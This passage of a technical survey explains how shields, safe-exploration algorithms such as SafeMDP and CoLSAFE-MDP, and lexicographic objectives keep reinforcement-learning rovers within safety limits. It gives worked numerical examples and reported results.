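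Heck and colleagues want a shield that works with any policy and needs no such declarations, so it has to make assumptions about how the policy would have acted on the paths not taken. An optimistic shield assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible on those paths, so it would allow the shortcut at both sites and break the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible, so it blocks the shortcut at both sites. It stays within the limit, but in practice it allows no more than the strictest shields.

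Their third solution builds a list of permitted choices. It begins with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the robot has made or tried to make. It adds a choice if even the riskiest policy the expanded list would permit stays within the limit. Once the northern shortcut is on the list, adding the southern one would exceed the limit. The result therefore depends on the order of the log, and a useless choice added early can keep a better one off the list.

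The robot can also build this list while it works. The shield then blocks a new risky choice the first time it comes up and may allow it from the next run onward. The robot updates the list only between runs because changing it during a run can let unsafe policies through, as Heck and colleagues prove.

The shields were tested on several small simulated problems. The table shows the results for a delivery drone that had learned to ignore safety, with a 20% limit on the probability of a crash.

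| Shield | Crash probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed limit on the extra risk of each step | 24.0% | about 100% |
| List built while working | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| List built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| List built from a log, ignoring the robot's history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield with a fixed limit per step made no difference here or in a power-management problem. In the latter, with a limit of 1%, the agent reached a bad state in 47.9% of runs, the same as without a shield. The list built from a log kept the risk at 1.0% and still allowed 79.2% of the agent's actions.

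The share of actions a shield allows only roughly indicates how useful it is, because the task may depend on an action it blocks. The new shields also need more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests. Even the slowest could check about 700 actions per second on one core of a server processor, but an onboard computer as slow as Perseverance's would manage far fewer.

### Shields for deadlines and moving targets

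The shields so far work on maps divided into cells, but a real robot moves continuously, and its rules often involve time. A robot may have to recharge every so often, perhaps at a station that is itself moving. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, write such rules in signal temporal logic, which adds time windows and continuous quantities to ordinary temporal logic. One of their rules is

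G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 ∨ charger 2).

G means "always" and F means "at some point". Counting from each step from 0 to 210, the robot must visit one of the two chargers within the next 90 steps.

To enforce the rule they use a control barrier function, a formula that gives a positive number as long as the robot can still comply. For a single charger, the number is the time to spare in the worst case:

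margin = time left − (distance + charger's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − strongest disturbance)

Suppose the charger is 20 metres away and the robot has 60 steps left to reach it. In each step, the charger can move 0.2 metres and the robot can move 1.1 metres, but the robot can lose up to 0.1 metres to wind or slipping. In the worst case, the charger moves 12 metres farther away over the 60 steps and the robot advances only 1 metre per step, so the margin is 60 − (20 + 12) / 1 = 28 steps.

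The shield lets this margin shrink in each step by at most γ times its current value, where γ is a number the designer chooses (not the discount factor). Suppose γ is 0.1 and the charger is standing still. Driving away from it at 1 metre per step shrinks the margin by 1.8, and waiting shrinks it by 0.8. When the margin is 28, the limit is 2.8, so the robot may do either. At 10 the limit is 1.0, so the robot may wait but not drive away at that speed. At 5 the limit is 0.5, so the robot has to start moving towards the charger. Because the limit tightens gradually, the robot doesn't have to turn around at the last moment.

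If the learner's command would break this limit, the shield makes the smallest correction that satisfies it, which it finds by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. If the robot is too slow for any correction to work, the optimisation relaxes the limit by an amount ε, at a heavy penalty. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot then misses its deadline by at most ε/γ steps. The theorem does not give the size of ε in advance. The learner stores the corrected command, following the advice to credit rewards to the action actually taken.

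In simulation, the robot had to watch over a goal area and obey the charging rule in runs of 300 steps. It satisfied the rule in 99.56% of training runs. A harder rule required it to visit two randomly moving targets, stay at each for 10 steps and recharge regularly. It satisfied that rule in 95.2% of training runs. Under both rules, the robot received less reward than one trained without rules, because it had to keep leaving the goal area.

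The failures were mainly late arrivals, which Yüksel and colleagues describe as extended deadlines. That is fair for a visit to a survey point, but a robot whose battery runs out two steps before the charger has failed completely, so designers would have to set the deadline earlier than the true one. The simulated robot could also move in any direction immediately, whereas a rover needs time to turn. The researchers leave treating such vehicles fully to later work.

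### Software for building shields

Few people in reinforcement learning have used shields, partly because the software came from a different field. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a Python library that connects their earlier shield-building tool, Tempest, to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learners and simulated environments.

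The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety question and a threshold. In one example, the question is how low the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps can be, and the threshold is 0.05. The user must also write a short function that translates the robot's observations into states of the model. Before training, the program calculates the risk of every action in every state once. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

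TempestPy compares each action with the threshold separately, without counting earlier risks. As in the earlier example of the samples on the gravel, a threshold of 0.05 therefore does not limit the risk over the whole run to 5%.

Writing the model is still the hard part. Pranger and Könighofer also provide MinigridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with random movements and additional agents. The software generates the models for these worlds automatically, which makes them useful for learning how shields work and for comparing methods, but it cannot do the same for a Martian slope.

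### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their guarantees apply only to the model, which may differ from the world the robot drives in. If the map labelled the gravel in B3 as rock, the shield would let the rover drive onto it every time, and the proof would still be correct. Koenighofer and colleagues concede this, adding that a shield can keep a robot out of any state marked as a collision but cannot ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle. Rovers usually face this problem. Spirit and Perseverance, for example, both drove onto crusts that looked firm.

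A shield needs much less knowledge than a full simulator because its model leaves out everything unrelated to safety. For the game of Pacman, for example, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ignored the coins and modelled only the player and the ghost, which still left more than 100,000 states. Designers can also build a shield for the worst case. The first grid shield needed no probabilities, only a list of what might happen in each cell. This protects against wrong estimates of how often the rover slips, but not against a cell where nobody knew it could slip. When the robot can observe only part of its state, a shield can likewise treat actions whose safety is uncertain as unsafe.

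A third approach learns the probabilities from data and allows for errors in them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability in the model with an interval. The shield then permits only policies that stay within the risk limit for every combination of values in those intervals. The robot again keeps track of its remaining risk budget, so the limit applies to the whole run.

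Suppose the rover has slipped 4 times in 100 trials on gravel, and the shield's threshold is a 5% chance of slipping. A shield that used only the best estimate, 4%, would allow the crossing. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 9.9%, so a robust shield blocks the crossing because the upper end is above 5%. After 400 slips in 10,000 trials, the interval is only about 3.6% to 4.4%, and the robust shield allows it.

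This calculation is for one probability. To be 95% confident about a whole model with 1,000 uncertain probabilities, each interval must hold with 99.995% confidence, which makes the intervals wider. Data alone cannot rule out an event that has never occurred, so the designers must either know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

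Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit. They earned less with few samples, but their reward approached that of a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples increased. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest sample sizes left too much uncertainty for the researchers to build a robust shield.

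The proof is stronger evidence than the experiment. The researchers measured safety on 15 runs per configuration, with three repetitions. A robot that fails in 5% of runs has a 46% chance of completing 15 runs without failing.

They also collected their samples from a simulator, where they could try every action in every state as often as they liked, including the deadly ones. A rover cannot repeatedly slide into a sand trap to find out how slippery the edge is, so it would have to rely on simulated sand or, like the methods for exploring unknown terrain, infer the danger from safer ground nearby.

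## How can a robot explore ground whose dangers it does not know?

Cautious exploration extends a small safe area step by step. It works if the hazard changes gradually from place to place. A gentle slope under the rover then means the slope a metre away can't be very steep, so the rover can judge new ground before it drives there.

Several later methods build on an algorithm called SafeMDP, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) presented in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. It repeats the last five of these steps:

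1. Start with a safe seed, a set of cells that the designers know to be safe. A single cell is enough if the rover can stay there.
2. Measure the hazard.
3. Calculate a range for each cell that contains the true hazard with high probability.
4. Mark the cells where the hazard must be within the limit even in the worst plausible case.
5. Remove any marked cell that the rover cannot reach and leave again through safe cells. The cells that remain are the certified safe set.
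6. Drive to the certified cell where a measurement would help most to extend the set.

The algorithm stops when the ranges are narrow enough that more measurements would add little.

### One certification in numbers

Suppose the limit is a slope of 25 degrees, cells are 1 metre wide, and the slope never changes by more than 3 degrees per metre. This maximum rate of change is called the Lipschitz constant, L. The rover can mark a cell as safe if, for some cell it has already certified,

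highest plausible slope there + L × distance ≤ limit.

The rover measures a slope of 14 degrees at its starting point, accurate to within 2 degrees, so the slope there is at most 16 degrees. The slope changes by at most 3 degrees per metre, so three metres away it can be at most 16 + 3 × 3 = 25 degrees. The rover can therefore mark every cell up to 3 metres away as safe.

The rover drives to the edge of this area and measures 20 degrees, again accurate to within 2. From here it can add only 1 metre, because 22 + 3 × 1 = 25. In the next cell it measures 22 degrees. Repeated measurements reduce the error to 1 degree, but the slope could still be 23 degrees here and 26 in the next cell. The rover has to stop, although the ground under it measures 3 degrees below the limit and the next cell may well be safe.

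### Keeping a way back

A rover can often drive down a slope that it couldn't climb. On a map with 1-metre cells, a rover with a climbing limit of 25 degrees can climb at most 47 centimetres from one cell to the next. If it drops 60 centimetres onto a crater floor, it may be undamaged but can't return the same way.

SafeMDP therefore lets the rover enter a new cell only if there is a safe route from that cell back to the area it certified earlier, a condition called returnability. To find such cells, the computer starts from the old area and adds each marked cell from which a single move leads into it. It then adds the marked cells one move further out, and so on until it finds no more. A shield uses a similar backward calculation on a known map, but the rover has to repeat it as its map grows.

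The algorithm looks for certified cells where the most favourable plausible measurement would allow it to certify new ones. It picks the cell with the widest range of plausible measurements and sends the robot there by the shortest safe path.

### How wide should the range be?

SafeMDP calculates its ranges with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the hazard in each cell from all the measurements so far. Nearby measurements count most, and the standard deviation of the prediction grows with distance from them. The range extends √β standard deviations to each side of the prediction, and the safety proof sets

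β = 2B + 300 × γ × [ln(t / δ)]³.

B limits how irregular the hazard can be, t is the number of measurements, and δ (delta) is the permitted probability of any unsafe move. γ measures how much t measurements can reveal and is not the discount factor here. With δ at 5% and 100 measurements, the range would extend more than 360 standard deviations to each side, even if B were 0 and γ only 1. A rover using ranges that wide would hardly ever certify new ground.

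In the experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, so each cell's range extends 1.4 standard deviations either side of its estimate. They also tested each cell directly against its own range instead of using L. Under the model, a cell that only just passes this test has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. They explain that this setting aims at safety in each round, not over all rounds together, so the theorem does not cover their results.

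### From avoiding craters to collecting science

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), by Moldovan and Abbeel, reports an early test with a simulated rover on a 50-by-100 grid of Martian elevations measured from orbit. At a safety level of 98%, the rover covered more ground than one that explored without restrictions, which soon got stuck in a crater, but planning each step took about 3.6 times as long. According to Turchetta and colleagues, the method has to solve a large linear programme at every step, and the cells in the Mars test were 20 metres wide.

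Turchetta and colleagues divided an area of 120 by 70 metres into 1-metre cells. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. They modelled the rover on NASA's Curiosity, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and set the limit at 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

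The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. A rover that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Without the rule for choosing useful cells, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. The full method achieved both safety and good coverage only after the researchers had tuned the Gaussian process. At a new site, engineers would have to choose those settings before they knew the terrain.

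SafeMDP maps safe ground but does not account for its scientific value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* added a second phase in 2020. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the set of states certified as safe, then searches within that set for the policy with the highest reward.

The rover shouldn't spend the whole mission on the first phase, so the algorithm has a test for stopping early. It assumes the lowest plausible reward on certified ground and the highest plausible reward on ground that might still turn out to be safe. If the best plan under these assumptions stays on certified ground, more exploration can't lead to a better one. For example, if the rover can earn at least 55 points on certified ground and at most 50 with any plan that goes beyond it, it can stop exploring.

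The Mars test used the 40-by-30 grid with the 25-degree limit. The table shows each method's reward as a share of what a rover would earn if it knew all the hazards and rewards in advance.

| Method | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 34% |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 49% |
| Earlier method that explores and collects reward together | 59% |
| SNO-MDP with early stopping | 78% |
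| SNO-MDP with early stopping based on probabilities | 81% |

No method took an unsafe action. The best-scoring version weights uncertified ground by its probability of being safe, so it doesn't delay for ground that is unlikely to be safe. There is no proof, however, that its final policy is close to optimal.

### Replacing the Gaussian process

The computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about 1,000 times as long. This is a serious problem for a rover with processors as slow as Perseverance's. CoLSAFE-MDP, a method Murali and colleagues published in September 2026, replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler estimate.

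CoLSAFE-MDP estimates the hazard in a cell as a weighted average of all measurements within a fixed distance λ (here not a Lagrange multiplier), using the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. For each cell, it stores only three running totals: the weighted measurements, the weights and the squared weights. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within λ, so the time per update does not grow as measurements accumulate.

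If N measurements lie within λ and all have a weight of 1, the true value differs from the average by at most

L × λ + (σ / N) × √(1 + N) × √(2 × ln[(2 × number of cells / δ) × √(1 + N)]),

where σ (sigma) describes the measurement noise. The first term allows for differences between the cell and its neighbours, and it stays the same however often the rover measures. Only the second term shrinks.

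Murali and colleagues tested the method on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees. They expressed slopes as tangents, so the limit was 0.554. With their settings (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 5%), the margin of error is 0.35 after one measurement, 0.15 after 10 and 0.10 after 100.

Suppose the measurements on a patch average 0.364, a slope of 20 degrees, and the next cell is 1 unit away. After 10 measurements, the slope in that cell could be as high as 0.364 + 0.146 + 0.08 = 0.590, which is over the limit. After 100 measurements, it can be at most 0.364 + 0.101 + 0.08 = 0.545, so the cell passes. The method saves computation but needs more measurements, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge.

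The safety proof works one cell at a time. If the old cells are safe, their ranges are correct and L is large enough, then every new cell that passes the test is also safe. With δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the ranges of all cells are correct at every step. The proof therefore limits the risk over the whole exploration, while some shields limit only the risk of each separate step.

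In the Mars test they compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP:

| Result | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Reported number of certified cells | 1,979 | 674 |
| Average reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

CoLSAFE-MDP's reported advantage of nearly three times as many certified cells is hard to interpret. A 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and one-sixth of them were unsafe, which leaves about 1,330. The figure of 1,979 therefore can't be a count of different safe cells, and the paper doesn't explain it.

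The single violation is also weak evidence against SNO-MDP. Murali and colleagues changed the settings from the 2020 paper, which they say was necessary to reproduce its results. In their other test, on an artificial 20-by-20 grid, neither method broke the limit. They then used the same settings on Mars, including L = 0.08. If neighbouring cells are 1 unit apart, this value requires the ground to take at least seven cells to go from flat to 29 degrees. The proof applies to the Martian grid only if this is true everywhere on it.

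The speed advantage is more convincing because it follows from how the estimate works. Whether it helps a rover depends on how long the extra measurements take. Perseverance can drive about 42 centimetres during ten seconds of computation, so even a short extra drive would cancel the saving in this test. The saving would be far larger on a much slower processor or after thousands of measurements.

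The 2016, 2020 and 2026 tests all took their Martian terrain from around 30 or 31 degrees south and 202 degrees east, so the results show little about how well the methods would work elsewhere on Mars.

### When the rover slips sideways

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP all assume that the rover goes exactly where it is told, but a rover on sand may slide into a neighbouring cell that it has not certified as safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and instead uses known probabilities for where each move can end.

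The method adds two requirements to the hazard limit. Every cell where a move might end must be safe, not only the intended one. The robot must also be able to get back to the certified area from each of those cells, even if it slips again on the way. The computer removes cells that fail either test and repeats the check until there are none left to remove.

They compared it with an earlier method that assumes the robot moves exactly as commanded, though they let that method check its next intended position and replan. In the first test, the simulated robot moved on a grid, where it followed commands only 35% of the time and otherwise went diagonally. In the second, it moved through continuous space with random errors in its position. Both tests used eight maps with hazards such as craters. They ran 80 trials on the grid and 425 per method in continuous space.

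| Test and method | Reached the goal safely | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: exact motion assumed | 35% | 65% |
| Grid: random motion included | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous: exact motion assumed | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous: random motion included | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous: random motion, shrinking margin | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The version with the shrinking margin accepts slightly more risk each time it finds nowhere new to go. This helped more robots reach the goal but also led to more violations. The continuous version no longer guarantees a way back, because that would require tracking complicated shapes instead of a list of cells. Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations and failures mainly to poor Gaussian process settings.

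A robot that moves continuously can also meet danger between two safe points. If both points are exactly at the slope limit of 25 degrees, the ground between them could get steeper for half the distance and then ease back to 25. Shinde and colleagues therefore lower the limit by half of L times the longest step. If L is 3 degrees per metre and the longest step is 1 metre, the limit falls to 23.5 degrees.

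The hardware test used a robot arm rather than a rover. The arm had to push past snack cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam without tipping them too far. It succeeded in an easy and a hard arrangement, while an arm that went straight for its goal knocked cans over. This shows that the method can run on a real robot, but it isn't evidence about driving on sand.

### Feeling for soft ground

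In the Martian tests from 2016 onwards, a move was unsafe because the ground was too steep, but a slope map cannot show dangers like the sand that trapped Spirit. Jiang, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments*, use a legged robot that tests the ground as it walks through proprioception, the sensing of its own movements and forces. The robot measures how hard its legs press and how far they sink, then estimates how much it will slip and how strong the soil is.

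The limit is a slip of 0.5, at which the robot covers only half the distance it would cover without slipping. Perseverance's slip at Midtoya was over 0.94. If L is 2 per metre and the robot measures a slip of 0.1, the true slip could be about 0.12. The robot can then certify ground up to (0.5 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.19 metres away, so it extends its safe area by centimetres at a time.

The robot must also decide which point on the edge of the certified area to visit next. It could choose one that brings it closer to its goal or one that is likely to open up more safe ground. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of combining these aims. One follows a fixed schedule, putting the goal first for two decisions and exploration first for the third, and uses the other aim to break ties. Their own method, PSANE, scores each point on both aims and multiplies the two scores.

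For example, suppose the total distance from the robot to point A and on to the goal is 5 metres, and going to A could open up 3 new cells. For point B, the distance is 8 metres, but the robot could open up 20 cells. The published formulas give goal scores of 0.61 for A and 0.45 for B, and exploration scores of 0.26 for A and 0.86 for B. A ranks higher when the schedule puts the goal first. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.16 for A and 0.39 for B, so PSANE goes to B.

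In a physics simulation based on measurements of artificial lunar soil, the robot always reached the goal safely with both PSANE and the fixed schedule. In the smoother of two environments, it took 112 seconds and walked 14.5 metres on average with PSANE, compared with 209 seconds and 31.9 metres with the fixed schedule, which caused detours when it switched aims. In a separate exploration test without a goal, PSANE certified 67% of the safe area in 1,000 seconds, and the fixed schedule certified 59%.

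A robot that walked straight to the goal got stuck every time. One that stayed on ground certified as safe, but did not try to expand that area, succeeded in two of three runs in the smoother environment and none in the other. It failed because it kept stopping at the edge of the safe area.

Each result comes from only three runs, and the times for the schedule varied widely, so the true advantage of PSANE could be much smaller. The comparison also tests only one schedule, and another might avoid some detours, perhaps by exploring first until a route to the goal appears. Both methods treated uncertified ground as an obstacle, so safety was not part of the trade-off.

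### When the ground breaks the rules

The method's most obvious weakness is that it can miss sudden changes in the terrain. In the worked example, a measurement of 14 degrees let the rover certify everything within 3 metres as safe, which would include a trench 2 metres ahead. Turchetta and colleagues say that without prior knowledge, no method can keep every visited state safe if the hazard level can jump abruptly.

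Jiang and colleagues tested sharp changes in soil strength in their second environment, and neither PSANE nor the fixed schedule broke the safety limit. This is encouraging, but a method that failed in a third of runs would still have a 30% chance of completing three runs without a failure. They also set L from the simulation's true slip values, which a real rover would not have. They suggest using more cautious values of L or dividing the terrain by type where the ground may change abruptly.

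If L is too low, the rover may certify dangerous ground, and if it is too high, the rover may be unable to explore. If the slope can really change by 6 degrees per metre instead of 3, a cell that the rover certified from 3 metres away could have a slope of 34 degrees. If the designers choose 10 degrees per metre to be safe, the rover can certify only 0.9 metres of new ground from its first measurement. That is less than one cell, so the rover never leaves its starting point.

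Estimating L during the drive only partly solves this. L must be at least as large as the steepest change the rover has measured so far, but the ground ahead may change faster. Orbital maps can help with slope, although they miss changes smaller than a pixel. A Gaussian process has the same difficulty, because its settings determine how far from a measured point the measurement still counts as evidence about the ground. Shinde and colleagues list the choice of L and of these settings among the main limitations of their method.

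On a crust like the one that trapped Spirit, more slope measurements would make the rover more certain of the slope, but not of whether the ground would hold it. Testing the soil with a leg gives a more relevant measurement, but the robot has to touch the ground to get it. A crust might hold during a light test and then break under the robot's full weight. The proofs assume that measurement errors average out to zero, so they don't cover a test that regularly makes weak ground seem strong.

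The rover can change the ground by driving on it. If its wheels break the crust on the way out, the certified route back may no longer be safe. SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP can't easily correct for this, because they keep the narrowest range found so far for each cell so that the certified set never shrinks.

Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, model hazards that vary across space and time. The truly safe area can shrink until the robot has no safe move left, so their planner tries to keep as many safe states as possible in the worst case that future measurements might show. They tested it in two simulations, one using real lunar terrain data.

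## How does a lexicographic objective put safety first?

SNO-MDP learns which ground is safe before it looks for the best reward there. A lexicographic objective also puts safety first, by ranking the objectives in order. A lower objective counts only when choosing among options that are equally good on all higher ones. With safety at the top, the learner looks for the safest policies and then picks the one with the highest task return.

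Under the strict rule, the rover stays parked, because Stay is the only option without risk. Designers can soften the rule with slack, the amount by which a higher-ranked objective may fall short of its best value to make room for a lower one. With slack on the loss probability, the choice takes three steps:

1. Find the lowest loss probability that any policy can achieve.
2. Keep every policy whose loss probability is within the slack of that figure.
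3. Among these, choose the policy with the highest task return.

| Slack in percentage points | Options that remain | Choice | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | Stay | 0 |
| 1 | Stay, Detour | Detour | 40 |
| 2 | Stay, Detour, Edge | Edge | 70 |
| 10 | All four | Direct | 100 |

If there are more than two goals, the designer gives each one except the last its own slack and repeats the second step for each.

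Slack is measured from the best achievable value, which is zero risk in this example, so a slack of two percentage points permits the same risk as a budget of 2%. But suppose winter makes every option three percentage points riskier, including staying parked. With a slack of one point, the planner still selects Detour, now at a risk of 4%, whereas no option meets a budget of 2%. Skalse and colleagues recommend the lexicographic approach for cases like this, where designers want the safest possible policy but don't know how much safety the environment allows. The drawback is that slack doesn't limit the total risk. If the safest option had a 30% chance of losing the rover, a slack of one point would permit 31%.

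### Why a strict ranking needs some slack too

Even designers who want a strict ranking need a little slack, because estimated values almost never tie exactly. Suppose two routes both have a true loss probability of 1%, and engineers simulate each one 1,000 times. They would expect about ten losses per route, but the chance of getting the same number for both is only about 9%. When the counts differ, one route looks safer by luck, and a strict ranking selects it even if the other would return twice as much science. The Q-values from a neural network are long decimals that practically never tie, so under a strict ranking the task would have almost no influence on the choice.

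One way to create ties is to stop counting improvements beyond a certain level. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári did this in 1998 with an algorithm that clips each value at a threshold. If the threshold is a 98% chance of survival, actions with 98.5% and 99.5% both count as 98%, and the next goal decides between them. Tercan and Prabhu call this algorithm and its later variants thresholded lexicographic Q-learning in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In 2015 Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib used slack instead, in a planning algorithm for known MDPs. For a traveller, a threshold could be arriving within 30 minutes, whereas slack could be accepting a trip up to 20% longer than the fastest possible.

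### Filtering the actions

Skalse and colleagues' learner estimates a separate Q-value for each goal. In each state, it discards every action whose safety Q-value is more than a tolerance τ (tau) below the highest available. This tolerance applies to each decision separately. The learner then takes the remaining action with the highest task Q-value.

Suppose the safety reward is −1 when the rover is lost and 0 otherwise. In a cell beside the sand, the estimates might be as follows, with a tolerance of 0.001:

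| Action | Safety Q-value | Task Q-value | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | −0.0100 | 12 | Yes |
| Follow the margin | −0.0107 | 31 | Yes |
| Drive straight on | −0.0140 | 58 | No |

The cut-off is −0.0110, so the rover follows the margin. With a tolerance of 0.005 it would drive straight on.

The learner also has to change how it updates its estimates. Ordinary Q-learning adds the value of the best action in the next state. For the task, the lexicographic version may use only the actions that pass the safety filter there:

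new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′ among permitted actions) − Q(s, a)]

In the first Q-learning example, the estimate for driving forward was 20, the reward was −1 and the best action in the next cell was worth 50, so the estimate rose to 22.4. If the filter forbids that action and the best permitted one is worth 30, the new target is −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26 and the estimate rises only to 20.6. If the update still used the forbidden action's value, the rover would learn to head for cells whose high value depended on an action it could not take. The safety Q-values follow the ordinary rule because nothing ranks above safety.

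The filter doesn't protect the rover during training. To explore, the learner sometimes picks a random action from the full list, including actions the filter would discard. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety while learning it.

### When the learner converges

Skalse and colleagues prove that the learner converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

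- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
- The learning rates for each action in each state add up to infinity, but their squares do not. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has this property.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true Q-values of any two actions in the same state.

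The condition on learning rates requires the rover to try every action in every state infinitely often, including driving into the sand, so it can be met only in a simulator.

The condition on the tolerance is too strict as printed. If two actions tied exactly, the smallest difference would be zero and no tolerance could qualify, yet the second goal matters only when there are ties. The proof seems to need only the smallest difference that isn't zero. Nobody knows that number in advance either, so the researchers also prove what happens with any fixed tolerance. In the long run, the safety value of the learned policy falls short of the best possible by at most

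τ / (1 − γ).

With a tolerance of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the rover may give up a total of 0.1 in safety value, because it may give up 0.001 at every step and the discount weights of all future steps add up to 100. With the safety reward above, 0.1 is ten percentage points of discounted loss probability, as large as the gap between Stay and Direct. To keep the total within one percentage point, the designer would need a tolerance of 0.0001.

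The bound can't be improved in general. For example, a robot might have one state and two actions, one earning a safety reward of 0.001 per step and the other earning nothing. The robot loses 0.001 by choosing the worse action once. This loss is within the tolerance, so the robot may choose that action forever and lose the full 0.1.

A similar bound holds for the second goal but not for the third. Suppose the goals are survival, battery charge and science, in that order. The tolerance on survival may allow an action that is slightly better for the battery than any of the safest actions. The rover then takes that action, however bad it is for science.

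Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the tolerance very slowly during training. If it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the estimates for two equally good actions can still differ by more than the tolerance, and the learner wrongly discards one of the actions.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib's planning algorithm has a similar problem. It converges with suitable slacks, but Tercan and Prabhu say these are usually too tight to express what users want.

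### Ranking goals while adjusting a policy

Many robots use a policy with adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. A policy-gradient method estimates which small change in these numbers would most improve an objective, then makes that change. Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic version has two stages:

1. Improve safety until it stops rising, and record the value reached, k.
2. Improve the task return while keeping safety at k − τ or above.

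In the second stage, a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the safety limit, as in a constrained MDP. The limit comes from the best safety value the learner has found, rather than from the designer.

Finishing one stage before starting the next can be slow, so the algorithm runs both together at different speeds. The learning rate for the task becomes ever smaller relative to the rate for safety, so the policy has time to recover its safety after each small change for the task. If the two rates are β₁ and β₂, each update moves the policy by

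(β₁ + λ × β₂) × safety gradient + β₂ × task gradient.

With β₁ = 0.01, β₂ = 0.001 and λ = 5, safety has a weight of 0.015 and the task has a weight of 0.001, a ratio of 15 to 1. The objective is a weighted sum, as in the penalty method, but the algorithm adjusts the weights itself.

The guarantee depends on the underlying learning method. Many such methods find only a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. If the learner settles on a route with a 3% risk when a very different route has a 1% risk, it will use 3% as the safety standard when it optimizes the lower-priority objectives.

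Adding goals doesn't seem to slow learning much. In tests of several versions of the algorithms on random problems with 256 or 512 states, training time grew more slowly than the number of goals.

### Policies that never reach the goal

Larger slacks cause a different failure, which Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate with a small maze. In rover terms, the first goal is to reach a charger and the second is to keep off rough ground. The rover starts in the bottom middle cell of a three-by-three grid, the charger is in the top middle cell, and the cell between them is rough. The rover can cross the rough cell and arrive in two moves, or go around by the right-hand column in four. Both routes reach the charger, so the designer wants the rover to go around.

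Suppose reaching the charger is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, driving straight up has a Q-value of 90 for the first goal, and turning right has a Q-value of 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9. The slack must therefore be at least 17.1 to permit the detour.

Now suppose the rover has reached the top right corner, next to the charger. Moving left is worth 100. Pushing against the edge of the grid leaves the rover where it is and is worth 90, because the Q-value is calculated as if the rover will go to the charger on the next step. With a slack of 17.1, both actions pass the filter. Neither takes the rover onto rough ground, so they tie on the second goal. The rover can push against the edge forever, because at every step doing so is worth only 10 points less than moving left.

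To rule this out, the slack would have to be below 10, but the detour requires at least 17.1. A slack can meet both requirements only if the discount factor is below about 0.62. With a discount factor of 0.6, for example, any slack between 38.4 and 40 works. However, designers usually choose a discount factor close to 1.

Thresholds don't help. If the threshold is 100, only the final move into the charger reaches it. At every earlier step the rover maximises the first goal, so it drives over the rough cell. If the threshold is 70, turning right at the start is acceptable, but so is pushing against the edge in the corner.

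A longer maze shows a second problem. It has four bands of bad ground, and avoiding any of them takes two extra steps. The first and last bands carry a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, so a designer might want the rover to avoid only the first and last. With the same numbers as before, the last detour lowers the score on the first goal by 17.1 points and the one before it by 13.9, because discounting shrinks the loss from detours further from the charger. Any slack that permits the last detour therefore permits all of them. A threshold low enough to permit the first detour also permits all the later ones.

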